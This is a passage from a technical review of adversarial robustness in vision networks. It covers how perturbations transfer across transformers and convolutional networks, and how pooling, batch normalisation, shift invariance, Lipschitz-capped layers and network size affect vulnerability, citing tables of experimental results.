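Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk (2021), in *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples*, found that perturbations often do not transfer between architectures, which suggests that architectures do not all learn the same non-robust features. They compared vision transformers with two groups of convolutional networks: conventional ResNets and Big Transfer (BiT) models, which train on a very large image collection before the target data set. For each pair of networks, they took 1,000 images that both classified correctly and recorded the highest transfer rate among three standard attacks. The table gives the ranges on CIFAR-10 at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255, leaving out a hybrid network and transfer between copies of the same network.

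| Perturbation made for | Fools another transformer | Fools a BiT model | Fools a ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 56–89% | 43–62% | 13–20% |
| BiT model | 5–20% | 51–76% | 7–9% |
| ResNet | 5–9% | 11–23% | 84–87% |

Perturbations made for convolutional networks rarely fooled transformers. But layer type does not explain the whole pattern, because transfer was also weak between BiT models and ResNets, which are both convolutional. Perturbations made for transformers fooled BiT models far more often than those made for ResNets did. Transformers and BiT models both had extra training on a large image collection, which may have taught them similar features.

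The ImageNet results, at twice the perturbation budget, show the same pattern. Perturbations made for a ResNet-50 fooled the smaller BiT model 55% of the time, while those made for a larger BiT model fooled it only 28% of the time. Transfer also varied with image size. It was about 90% between a 12-layer and a 24-layer transformer that both took images 224 pixels on a side. Between two 24-layer transformers, one taking 224-pixel images and the other 512-pixel images, it was 65% in one direction and 43% in the other. Doubling the depth therefore affected transfer less than changing the input dimension did, though resizing a perturbation to fit the other network could also weaken it.

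*On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (2021) also reports that perturbations transfer well between networks of similar structure, and better from transformers to convolutional networks than the other way around. The paper attributes this partly to transformers relying less on high-frequency patterns, the fine detail that changes from one pixel to the next. A perturbation made of such detail could fool a convolutional network without changing a transformer's answer.

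The two kinds of network have many adversarial examples in common, but an attack on one network alone usually misses them. Mahmood and colleagues computed single perturbations against a transformer and a BiT model together, then let one of the two, chosen at random, classify each picture. The perturbations succeeded 74% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 92% on ImageNet. For the ImageNet average to reach 92%, at least 84% of the perturbations must fool both networks.

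Every network that Mahmood and colleagues tested fell to 0% robust accuracy under the two strongest direct attacks, so those results do not show which architectures are more robust.

### Similar accuracy, different vulnerability

*Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins* (Roy, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2026) separates the two issues more clearly. It compares four architectures of neural operator, a type of network that predicts an entire physical field, such as the flow of a coolant, from conditions at its boundary. All four were tested on a heat exchanger like those studied for advanced nuclear reactors. They received the same 102 inputs, and their average errors on clean data were between 1.3% and 1.5%. Roy and colleagues then searched for changes to a few inputs, within physical limits, that would raise the error to at least 30%.

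| Architecture | Success with one input changed | Success with three inputs changed |
|---|---|---|
| MIMONet | 9.4% | 13.1% |
| NOMAD | 8.6% | 22.6% |
| S-DeepONet | 17.1% | 94.5% |
| POD-DeepONet | 24.5% | 25.2% |

Among networks with almost the same accuracy on the same task, the success rate of attacks that changed three inputs varied about sevenfold. Which architecture was most vulnerable also depended on how many inputs the attack could change. Roy and colleagues explain these differences by how sensitive each network is and how many inputs that sensitivity is spread over. POD-DeepONet's sensitivity is concentrated in roughly one effective direction, but the network builds its output from a limited set of patterns, which caps the error. S-DeepONet's sensitivity is spread over about four effective directions, and its error has no such cap. If the architectures are sensitive to different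 inputs, a perturbation made for one should often have little effect on another.

These networks predict continuous fields from only 102 inputs, so the size of the differences may not carry over to image classifiers.

### Interference between features

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, looked for the cause in how a network stores what it has learned. They assume a network represents each concept, or feature, as a direction in the space of a layer's activations. A layer with *m* neurons has room for only *m* directions at right angles to one another. *Superposition* means the network stores more than *m* features, in overlapping directions, and can still recover approximately how strongly each one is present.

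If seven classes have evenly spaced directions in a plane, neighbours are 51 degrees apart, so one unit of evidence for a class also adds 0.62 to the score of each neighbour. This interference causes small errors on ordinary inputs, because they activate few features at once. An attacker can slightly activate many features in combinations that natural data never contain, so that the interference adds up in favour of the wrong class.

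Stevinson and colleagues first studied a small artificial task. The network receives evidence for *k* classes, passes it through a bottleneck of *m* dimensions and has to output the class with the largest total. A perturbation can change the correct answer, so they counted an attack as successful only if it changed the network's answer without changing the correct one. When the bottleneck had as many dimensions as there were classes, none of 1,000 attempts succeeded. When it had two dimensions, robust accuracy fell from 98.7% for two classes to 11.1% for eight.

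Adding classes to this task also adds inputs, but input dimension can't explain the fall in robust accuracy by itself if each class has the same number of inputs throughout. In that case, the network with five dimensions and ten classes has more inputs than the eight-class one, yet it is far more robust, with 87.2% robust accuracy. The narrow bottleneck must therefore matter too.

Stevinson and colleagues used the same task to find a possible explanation of transfer, training networks that differed only in their random seed. When the inputs were independent, each network arranged its class directions differently, and 5% of attacks transferred. Correlating the inputs in pairs raised this to 33%, and correlations that linked all the classes in a ring raised it to 98%. Networks with the same arrangement, apart from a rotation, have the same best perturbation. In this task the data determine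 transfer, as Ilyas and colleagues proposed, because they control which features overlap.

For real pictures, they inserted a bottleneck just before the class scores and varied its width. They repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with a vision transformer, a ResNet-50 and an MLP-Mixer, which combines parts of a picture through fully connected layers, without convolution or attention. They measured how each successful attack changed the scores of the eight classes other than the original and the new one. The table gives the correlation between those changes and those expected from the overlap of the class directions.

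| Bottleneck width | Transformer | ResNet-50 | MLP-Mixer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.15 |

The trend is the same for all three layer types, but geometry probably explains part of it. The average overlap between class directions was about 0.6 at width 2 and 0.12 at width 10 in every architecture. Any network that spreads its classes evenly would give similar values, because ten evenly spaced directions in a plane overlap by 0.61 on average, and ten directions spread as widely as possible in ten dimensions overlap by 0.11. A two-dimensional bottleneck also leaves an attack few ways to move from one class to another, so the attack's effect on the remaining classes is easy to predict.

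The experiment gives much weaker support for width as a cause of vulnerability in image classifiers. Widening the transformer's bottleneck from 2 to 10 raised its clean accuracy from 57.6% to 89.1%, but its robust accuracy at a budget of 2/255 rose only from 11.5% to 13.8%. The share of correctly classified images that survived the attack fell from about 20% to 15%. Stevinson and colleagues take the flat robust accuracy as evidence that vulnerability is not just a lack of capacity. Removing most of the overlap also did not make the transformer robust. Width affected which perturbations succeeded much more than how many did. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not that it is necessary, and the evidence for sufficiency comes from the artificial task.

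The effective width of a layer also depends on training. In a transformer without an inserted bottleneck, 95% of the variation in a 384-neuron layer lay in 29 directions. A stronger penalty on large weights reduced that number to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. A penalty that shrinks leftover starting weights may therefore also force features to overlap.

Overlap between class directions is unlikely to explain all transfer. When Stevinson and colleagues started from a transformer pretrained on ImageNet, the CIFAR-10 classes ended up in a different order around the bottleneck in each run. Under their explanation, such networks should share few perturbations. Yet Mahmood and colleagues found transfer rates of 90% to nearly 100% between separately trained copies of their transformers, which were also pretrained on a large dataset. Those networks had no inserted bottleneck, and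 the copies may have started from the same pretrained weights, so their shared weaknesses could lie in earlier layers.

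## Layers and activations that change vulnerability

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that average pooling, which averages small blocks of values, is an exception to their rule because it shrinks a random network's input gradient. Later studies found other components that change vulnerability while the number of inputs stays fixed. Some change the size of the gradients, some change the margins, and some make adversarial training work better.

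### Average pooling

In the path count for random networks, a layer whose neurons have *a* inputs each multiplies a path's average squared contribution by 1/*a*. In a layer that averages separate blocks of *a* values, every connection has the fixed weight 1/*a*, whose square is 1/*a*². Each pooling layer therefore shrinks the average squared gradient by a further factor of *a*. For *n* pooling layers that average over $a_1, \dots, a_n$ values, Theorem 11 gives the length of each score's gradient as

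$$\|\nabla f_k\|_2 \propto \frac{1}{\sqrt{a_1 a_2 \cdots a_n}}.$$

Three layers that each average blocks of 2 by 2 values make the gradient $\sqrt{4 \times 4 \times 4} = 8$ times shorter. That would cancel the increase that the square-root rule predicts when pictures grow from 32 to 256 pixels on a side. If a network used only average pooling to shrink each picture to one value per channel, the gradient's $\ell_1$ norm would not grow with picture size.

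A shorter gradient helps only if the margin doesn't shrink as much. If the four values in a block are equal, averaging leaves them unchanged and the network keeps the full benefit. If they vary independently around zero, their mean is typically half as large as the individual values, so the signal shrinks by the same factor as the gradient. Neighbouring values in a photograph are usually similar, so some benefit should remain.

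Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with networks of six convolutional layers. After every second layer, the network halved the picture's width and height by average pooling, by max pooling (which keeps the largest value in each block) or by a strided layer. They trained 20 networks of each type. All three types were about equally accurate. The average-pooling networks were the most robust, but by a smaller margin than the theorem predicts. After training, the gradients of the average-pooling networks were about ten times larger than at initialisation, which did not happen in the strided networks. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues could not explain the difference. The theorem fixes only the pooling weights, so training can enlarge the weights around them.

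### Batch normalisation

The networks in that experiment also contained batch normalisation, a layer that speeds up training and appears in most convolutional networks. It rescales each neuron's summed input *h* using the mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ of that input over a batch of training pictures:

$$\hat{h} = \gamma\,\frac{h - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + c}} + \beta.$$

The network learns $\gamma$ and $\beta$, and *c* is a small constant that prevents division by zero. At test time, the layer normally uses averages of $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ stored during training.

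*Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability* (Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues, 2019) compares networks with and without batch normalization after standard training. The table gives their accuracy before and after an iterated $\ell_\infty$ attack. SVHN is a dataset of photographed house numbers, and the VGG networks are plain stacks of convolutional layers. For ImageNet, an answer counts as correct if the right class is among the network's top five.

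| Data and network | Clean, without | Clean, with | Attacked, without | Attacked, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, VGG with 8 layers | 92.6% | 94.5% | 27.1% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG with 8 layers | 87.9% | 88.7% | 52.9% | 35.7% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 94.6% | 95.9% | 20.3% | 14.9% |
| ImageNet, VGG with 16 layers | 90.4% | 91.5% | 32.8% | 22.0% |

The WideResNet used as the version without the layer still had one just before its classifier, which may be why the gap is smaller for WideResNet. On CIFAR-10, the attack could change each pixel value by about 2/255 of the pixel range.

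Hidden gradients could in principle make the unnormalised networks look more robust than they are. To test this, Galloway and colleagues exchanged perturbations between the two kinds of network on ImageNet. Perturbations made for normalised networks did less damage to unnormalised ones than the reverse. This suggests that the difference in robustness is real, but perturbations made for normalised networks may simply transfer less well. Benz, Zhang and Kweon (2020) report in *Batch Normalization Increases Adversarial Vulnerability and Decreases Adversarial Transferability* that networks without batch normalisation are better sources for transferred attacks.

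Benz and colleagues also replicated the main effect. A ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 kept 29.2% accuracy at an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.25 without normalisation and 9.2% with it, while clean accuracy rose from 92.2% to 95.6%. They also tried three other kinds of normalisation, which compute their statistics separately for each image. All four kinds lowered robust accuracy in all seven combinations of data set and network tested.

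The replication helps narrow down the cause. *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability* points to lost information about the distances between inputs, and to earlier theory in which stacked batch-normalisation layers make gradients grow exponentially with depth. But a single such layer caused most of the damage in one of its experiments, so growth with depth can't be the whole explanation. *Towards an Adversarially Robust Normalization Approach* (2020) attributes the vulnerability to the way the layer estimates its statistics, which adversarial pictures disturb by shifting the distribution of the layer's inputs. That cannot explain why normalising each picture separately also does harm.

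Benz and colleagues argue instead that normalisation makes a network rely more on non-robust features, the faint but useful patterns that Ilyas and colleagues described. Without batch normalisation, their networks had difficulty learning from a data set that contained mainly such features. This explanation fits all four kinds of normalisation. Part of their evidence is indirect, however. They measure the robustness of features by how little the input gradient changes direction when they add noise to the picture. This measures the curvature of the loss, which could be high for other reasons.

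Batch normalisation does not always prevent robustness. Walter, Stutz and Schiele (2022), in *On Fragile Features and Batch Normalization in Adversarial Training*, adversarially fine-tuned only the batch-normalisation layers of a CIFAR-10 network and obtained some robustness. Adversarially training only those layers from scratch, with random features elsewhere, did not work. So features learned in standard training can support moderate robustness if these layers rescale them suitably.

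Under adversarial training, the harm from batch normalisation seems to depend on whether a batch mixes clean and altered pictures, whose statistics differ. *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale* (2019) reports that removing the clean pictures, or giving each kind of picture its own normalisation layers, made networks much more robust. Wang, Zhang and colleagues removed batch normalisation altogether in *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training* (2022). On ImageNet, this raised a ResNet-50's robust accuracy from 13.6% to 23.6% and its clean accuracy from 59.3% to 74.1%. But Benz and colleagues found that batch normalisation had only a limited influence on adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks.

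### Normalisation, weight penalties and picture size

Galloway and colleagues called batch normalisation a confounding factor in the 2019 study of input dimension, because it might have caused vulnerability to grow with $\sqrt{d}$ in trained networks. To test this, they enlarged MNIST digits from 28 pixels on a side to 56 and 84, and trained fully connected networks with two hidden layers, with and without one batch-normalisation layer. At the two larger sizes, they also tried a penalty on squared weights. The table gives accuracy under an iterated $\ell_\infty$ attack with a budget of 0.1.

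| Picture width | Neither | Batch normalisation only | Weight penalty only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 pixels | 66.7% | 22.9% | – | – |
| 56 pixels | 53.2% | 8.6% | 87.9% | 66.2% |
| 84 pixels | 47.6% | 6.1% | 87.9% | 65.1% |

They concluded that input dimension and vulnerability have no inherent relationship. The table supports this, but the weight penalty accounts for the result. Without the penalty, robust accuracy falls as the digits get larger, even without batch normalisation. With the penalty, it barely changes between 56 and 84 pixels, even with batch normalisation. Batch normalisation lowers robustness at every size, but it does not cause the decline as size increases.

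The range was wider for a linear classifier. With a penalty adjusted to the picture size, its accuracy under attack stayed within about 4% of its original value up to 112 pixels on a side, where the input dimension *d* is 16 times larger. Clean accuracy fell by about 1%.

These results fit the explanation that vulnerability comes from weights left over from initialization, which a weight penalty shrinks. Detailed photographs have fewer unused directions than enlarged digits, so the same penalty may reduce vulnerability less in networks trained on them.

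### Shift invariance

Convolutional networks recognise an object in much the same way wherever it appears in the picture. Singla, Ge and colleagues (2021) showed in *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness* that this property can make networks more vulnerable to adversarial attacks. Their simplest task has two pictures, one with a single white dot (value 1) and one with a single black dot (−1), each on a grey background (0).

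A fully connected network can base its answer on the pixel that contains the dot. The two pictures differ by 2 at that pixel, so an attacker needs an $\ell_2$ change of about 1 to reach the boundary. A fully shift-invariant classifier must give the same answer wherever the dot is, with the picture wrapping around at its edges. Singla and colleagues proved that such a classifier, if linear, can use only the sum of the pixel values. That sum is 1 for the white dot and −1 for the black one. Subtracting 1/*d* from each of the *d* pixels brings the white dot's sum to zero, with an $\ell_2$ change of only $1/\sqrt{d}$. For a grey picture of 28 by 28 pixels, this is 0.036, about 28 times smaller than the change needed to reach the fully connected network's boundary.

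Singla and colleagues then proved that training infinitely wide networks with one hidden layer on the two pictures produces these two linear boundaries. Ordinary trained networks behaved the same way. The fully connected network needed a change of about 1 at every picture size, while the convolutional network needed a change of about $1/\sqrt{d}$.

Average pooling can make a network more vulnerable, as it does for the convolutional network in the theory, which averages over all positions before it classifies. Compared with reading the dot's pixel directly, averaging *d* values makes the gradient $\sqrt{d}$ times shorter but the dot's contribution to the score *d* times smaller. The margin shrinks more than the gradient, so a smaller perturbation can change the classification.

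The effect also appeared on real data. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing pictures, fully connected networks were more robust than shift-invariant convolutional ones, and making a convolutional network less shift-invariant made it more robust. On SVHN, fully connected networks were more robust than ResNets. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, ResNet and VGG networks, which are fairly shift-invariant, were less robust than AlexNet (an early convolutional network), fully connected networks and transformers.

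Comparisons between whole networks are harder to interpret because the networks differ in more than shift invariance. In the ImageNet tests of Galloway and colleagues, AlexNet, which has no batch normalisation, kept 39.1% accuracy under attack. An 11-layer VGG kept 37.1% without batch normalisation and 26.1% with it, so normalisation can account for most of the gap between AlexNet and the normalised VGG. Experiments that vary shift invariance within one kind of network are better evidence.

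Singla and colleagues also used synthetic data to study when invariance reduces robustness. It did so when it effectively increased the dimension of the training data, but in a simple example the extra dimensions reduced robustness only if they also brought the classes closer together.

### Smooth activations

Smooth activations such as SiLU, which outputs $x/(1+e^{-x})$, lack the ReLU's kink at zero. This could help adversarial training, which uses slopes to construct each perturbation and then to adjust the weights. *Smooth Adversarial Training* (2020) reports that replacing ReLU with smooth approximations improved robustness without reducing accuracy or adding computation. With EfficientNet-L1, a large network, the method beat the previous best ImageNet results by 9.5 percentage points in accuracy and 11.6 in robustness. The network's size and design probably account for part of the gain.

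Attempts to reproduce the benefit of smooth activations found smaller gains. In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020), SiLU brought gains of 0.8 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.13 points with additional unlabelled images. The ranking of the other activations changed between the two settings, so smoothness itself did not predict robustness. *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (2022) compared activations after tuning the weight penalty for each one. Smooth activations mostly did no better than ReLU under a basic form of adversarial training, but SiLU gave meaningful improvements under a more advanced form.

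Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also found a gain of about one point when they adversarially trained a ResNet-50 with GeLU instead of ReLU. The effect is probably real but small, and it depends on the rest of the training recipe. GeLU works differently from the activation Min and Vidal proposed, which changes the solution that standard training reaches.

### Layers that cap the Lipschitz constant

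Some designers limit the gradient directly by building every layer so that it cannot enlarge a perturbation. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) reviews ten years of this work. The Lipschitz constant of a matrix multiplication, measured in $\ell_2$, is the largest factor by which it can stretch any input. The constant of a network is at most the product of its layers' constants. For an ordinary network this product is a loose upper bound, because the directions one layer stretches most are rarely the ones the next layer stretches most.

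Orthogonal layers avoid amplifying changes to their input. An orthogonal matrix $W$ satisfies $W^\top W = I$, so it only rotates or reflects its input and preserves its length. For example, it may turn (3, 4) into (3, −4), and both have length 5. The product of any number of such matrices is also orthogonal, so its spectral norm is exactly 1. If the activations do not stretch anything either, no score's gradient can be longer than 1, regardless of the input dimension, the depth and the training data.

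Ordinary gradient descent would destroy this property at the first step. One remedy is to add a penalty on $\|W^\top W - I\|^2$, but this makes the matrix only approximately orthogonal. Another is to compute the matrix from unrestricted parameters through a formula that always gives an orthogonal result. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) introduced BRONet, which uses

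$$W = I - 2\theta(\theta^\top\theta)^{-1}\theta^\top.$$

This matrix reverses every direction spanned by the columns of $\theta$ and leaves the directions perpendicular to them unchanged. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) instead changed the optimiser so that each step moves from one orthogonal matrix to another. Their network also uses no convolutions. They proved that a single-channel convolution preserves all distances only if its filter has one nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter only shifts the image and, if the entry is −1, reverses its sign. LipNeXt therefore mixes neighbouring positions by shifting some channels sideways or up and down.

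A known Lipschitz constant *L* gives a simpler form of the margin bound that Hein and Andriushchenko proved. If the top score leads its closest rival by *M*, no perturbation with an $\ell_2$ norm below

$$\frac{M}{\sqrt{2}\,L}$$

can change the answer. The factor $\sqrt{2}$ allows for the worst case, in which a perturbation lowers one score while raising the other. Computing this certificate takes a single pass through the network and no attack. It guarantees that the answer is stable, not that it is correct.

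Brau and colleagues illustrate the difference with one CIFAR-10 picture. An ordinary ResNet-56 classified it with a margin of 10.2, but a perturbation with an $\ell_2$ norm of about 0.07 was enough to reduce that margin to zero. A network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 was certified as robust to perturbations of up to about 0.24, which requires a margin of only 0.34.

The cap alone does not remove the square-root rule, because random ReLU networks follow the rule with score gradients of about the same length. A capped network avoids the rule only if its margins grow with the size of the picture. Margins can grow this way because distances between pictures also grow as $\sqrt{d}$. Two pictures that differ by 0.2 per value are 11 apart with 3,072 values and 89 apart with 196,608. Designers therefore train capped networks with losses that reward large margins. Without such a loss, a capped network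 may have certificates close to zero.

### Certified results and lost accuracy

*Certified accuracy* is the share of test pictures that a network classifies correctly with a certificate at least as large as the budget. It cannot exceed true robust accuracy. The table compares BRONet, the leading network of this kind in 2025, with the largest LipNeXt models of 2026 at an $\ell_2$ budget of 36/255, or about 0.14. CIFAR-100 has 100 categories, and Tiny-ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet. Hu and colleagues report the figures for both networks.

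| Data set | BRONet, clean | BRONet, certified | LipNeXt, clean | LipNeXt, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 81.6% | 70.6% | 85.0% | 73.2% |
| CIFAR-10, with generated pictures | 87.2% | 78.3% | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-100, with generated pictures | 61.6% | 49.1% | 63.6% | 55.2% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 41.2% | 29.0% | 45.5% | 35.0% |
| ImageNet | 49.3% | 37.6% | 57.0% | 41.2% |

The generated pictures are extra training data from an image generator. LipNeXt is also much larger in these comparisons. On CIFAR-10 without extra data, a LipNeXt about the size of BRONet had certified accuracy only 0.6 points higher than BRONet's.

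The normalised ResNet-50 of Benz and colleagues had a clean accuracy of 95.6% on CIFAR-10, which fell to 9.2% under attack at an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.25. LipNeXt had a certified accuracy of 58.8% without extra data at a slightly larger budget of 72/255, or 0.28. Both networks received 3,072 input values and were trained without attacks. They differed in loss function as well as layers, so the gap is not due to architecture alone. But LipNeXt's loss rewards a large margin, which guarantees robustness only if the layers limit the gradient.

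Lipschitz-constrained networks lose about 3 points of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 when trained with generated pictures, 11 without them, and nearly 20 on ImageNet, where a standard ResNet-50 reaches about 76%. The constraint itself does not make this loss inevitable, because dividing all of a network's scores by its Lipschitz constant reduces the constant to 1 without changing any decision. Accuracy falls mainly when networks are trained for larger margins. On ImageNet, a LipNeXt trained for a budget of 36/255 had a clean accuracy of 57.0%, while one trained for a budget of 1 had a clean accuracy of 41.0% and a certified accuracy of 22.4%.

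That larger budget allows a fairer comparison between data sets. An ImageNet picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 picture, so an $\ell_2$ budget of 1 allows about the same change per value as 36/255 does on CIFAR-10. At these budgets, certified accuracy falls from 73.2% on CIFAR-10 to 22.4% on ImageNet. ImageNet also has 100 times as many categories, so it is hard to say how much of the fall is due to dimension.

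Adversarially trained networks resist much larger perturbations, but without a guarantee. The best CIFAR-10 result Brau and colleagues cite is 74% robust accuracy, from a network trained on 300 million generated images. The standard CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 per value allows perturbations with an $\ell_2$ norm up to about 12 times the budget in the table.

Software errors can also make certificates wrong. Brau and colleagues describe a formal check that found serious flaws in one published certifier. In one demonstration, the program certified 98.42% of MNIST test digits at a radius of 1.58, even though adversarial examples existed within that distance. A common method for estimating a layer's Lipschitz constant approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early underestimates the constant and makes the certified radius too large. LipNeXt uses low-precision arithmetic, so whether its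 certificates are valid depends on rounding throughout training as well as in the final calculation.

Transformers have so far gained little from this approach. Standard attention multiplies quantities that each depend on the input, so its slope grows without limit as the input grows, and it has no Lipschitz constant. Researchers have built versions with one, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

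### Which effects contradict the claim

The theorem about random weights and the looser claim about trained networks fare differently against this evidence.

| Component | How it changes vulnerability | Relation to the theorem's assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Average pooling | Smaller gradients, sometimes smaller margins | Outside: fixed weights |
| Batch normalisation | Disputed; also hinders adversarial training on mixed batches | Outside: rescales by statistics of the data |
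| Shift invariance | Smaller margins | Convolutions inside, averaging over positions outside |
| Smooth activations | Slightly easier adversarial training | Outside: the theorem assumes ReLUs |
| Orthogonal layers | Capped gradients, which allow training for robust margins | Outside, but with the same gradient length before training |

None of these results refutes the theorem, because each involves trained weights or a component that the theorem excludes, or both. But several contradict the broader claim that architecture hardly matters. Batch normalisation, shift invariance and orthogonal layers all change the vulnerability of trained networks with the same number of inputs, often by a large amount. The results on smooth activations are weak evidence either way.

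Orthogonal layers are the clearest case because they are so similar to ordinary layers before training. Training can then lengthen the gradients of an ordinary network but not those of an orthogonal one. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues doubted that small changes to existing architectures would be enough, but suggested that the only remedy might be "tailored architectural constraints on the gradients", a description that fits orthogonal layers.

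## Network size and family under adversarial training

Most work on robust networks keeps ordinary layers and relies on adversarial training. Researchers then have to choose the network's size and family, usually convolutional or transformer. For the same images, image size and budget, this choice can change robust accuracy by less than one percentage point or by as much as about nine.

### Networks after standard training

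After standard training, the usual perturbation budgets hide any difference between networks because they are far larger than an attacker needs. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) compared a ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, a vision transformer of similar size, in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* Both reached about 77% clean accuracy on ImageNet. At an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.001, about a quarter of an 8-bit step, accuracy was 17.8% for the ResNet-50 and 22.1% for DeiT-S. At the standard ImageNet budget of 4/255, nearly 16 times larger, both fell to 0%. Even a network that took perturbations ten times larger to fool would lose most of its accuracy at that budget.

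Extra depth does not help either. In *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), a ResNet-18 and a ResNet-152 tested on face photographs had clean accuracies of 95.0% and 95.8%, but both fell to 0% at a budget of 0.031, or about 8/255. Researchers comparing architectures therefore have to use smaller budgets, measure the smallest damaging change (as the 2026 study of picture sizes did), or train the networks adversarially first.

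### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that a network can be too small to be robust. A model generally needs about as many parameters as training examples to fit those examples, but about *d* times as many to fit them smoothly, with a small Lipschitz constant, where *d* is the input dimension.

Suppose there are *n* training examples with *d* input values each, and the labels contain random noise with variance $\sigma^2$. With high probability, every network with *p* parameters whose mean squared training error is at most $\sigma^2 - \varepsilon$ has a Lipschitz constant of at least about

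$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}},$$

ignoring logarithmic factors. Here $\varepsilon$ measures how far the error is below the noise level, not the attacker's budget. The theorem makes three assumptions:

- A small change in the parameters makes only a small change in the network's function, and no parameter is extremely large.
- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, a form of concentration of measure in which any function with a small Lipschitz constant takes nearly the same value on most inputs. A mixture of several such distributions is also allowed.
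- The labels are noisy, and the network fits them more closely than the noise level, so it has memorised some of the noise.

The proof starts with a single function of Lipschitz constant *L* and random labels of 1 and −1. By isoperimetry, the function cannot take both values often, so it takes one of them with probability at most about $e^{-d/L^2}$. If both labels are common, the probability that the function fits all *n* examples is at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. A network with *p* parameters can represent roughly $e^p$ meaningfully different functions, again ignoring logarithms, so *p* must be at least about $nd/L^2$ for one of them to fit the data.

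This result links input dimension to network size. Bubeck and Sellke scale the inputs to a length of about 1, so a fixed $\ell_2$ perturbation corresponds to a constant change per value in the original picture. If *n* and *p* stay the same, multiplying the number of input values by 64 makes the minimum Lipschitz constant 8 times larger, as in the square-root rule. A network would need 64 times as many parameters to cancel this increase. The law depends on the number of parameters but not on how the network connects them.

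For MNIST, with 60,000 digits of 784 values each, *nd* is about 47 million. Bubeck and Sellke suggest replacing *d* with a smaller effective dimension, because digits vary in far fewer directions than they have pixels. An effective dimension of 15 to 150 gives 1 to 10 million parameters. They compare this with a 2018 experiment in which adversarially trained networks jumped from about 10% to 90% robust accuracy at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at around 3 million. They call the comparison highly speculative, partly because the theorem concerns training error and $\ell_2$ smoothness, while the experiment measured test accuracy under $\ell_\infty$ attacks.

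For ImageNet, they assumed 14 million images and an effective dimension about a hundred times smaller than the number of values per image. This gives a requirement of 10 to 100 billion parameters, compared with at most about a billion in the robust networks of the time. The estimate depends heavily on the effective dimension. They also cite a measured value of about 40, which would reduce the requirement to 560 million parameters, but they warn that such measurements may be too low for this purpose.

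The theorem's constants are also too loose to give a usable minimum network size. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) extends the result to networks with several outputs and to examples that depend on earlier ones. It restates the original bound with a factor of 1/512. If the isoperimetry constant is 1, the bound for MNIST is at most about $13/\sqrt{p}$ for a network with $p$ parameters. This is below 1 for any network with more than 180 parameters, so it places no real restriction on practical networks. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) derives versions of the law without the isoperimetry assumption.

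Even as a scaling law, the result gives only a necessary condition for robustness. A large network can still be fragile, and the law does not apply to a small network if training stops before it fits the noise. The law also does not explain why vulnerability grew when Simon-Gabriel and colleagues copied pixels, because copying leaves the effective dimension unchanged.

### Width, depth and layout

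Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*, distinguished two ways network size can affect robust accuracy. It can change clean accuracy, or it can change *perturbation stability*, their term for the share of images whose predicted label, right or wrong, stays the same under every perturbation within the budget.

They trained 34-layer WideResNets, a widened form of ResNet, on CIFAR-10 at three widths. They used TRADES, a training method that adds a penalty for changes in the output under attack, with $\lambda$ setting the penalty's strength. The table gives results under a 20-step attack with a budget of 8/255.

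| Width | Clean, $\lambda = 6$ | Stability, $\lambda = 6$ | Robust, $\lambda = 6$ | Best $\lambda$ | Robust, best $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.3% | 69.3% | 47.8% | 9 | 48.0% |
| 5 | 84.4% | 68.3% | 54.5% | 12 | 55.6% |
| 10 | 84.9% | 67.3% | 54.2% | 18 | 56.4% |

At the same $\lambda$, wider networks classified clean images better but were less stable. They needed a stronger penalty to benefit from their width, and even then, going from width 5 to width 10, which roughly quadruples the number of weights, gained only 0.8 points. Input gradients during training were larger in the wider networks. This is compatible with the law of robustness, which implies that a smooth fit needs many parameters, but not that training a network with extra parameters will produce one.

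The arrangement of layers also affects robustness. In *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021) started from a WideResNet with three stages of five blocks, each stage working at a lower resolution than the last. They adversarially trained 125 versions on CIFAR-10, with one, three, five, seven or nine blocks in each stage. Among versions with about 20 million parameters, robust accuracy varied by about 6 points, and some were more robust than versions with over 80 million. The five most robust versions all had one or three blocks in the final stage, while the original layout of five blocks per stage ranked 45th.

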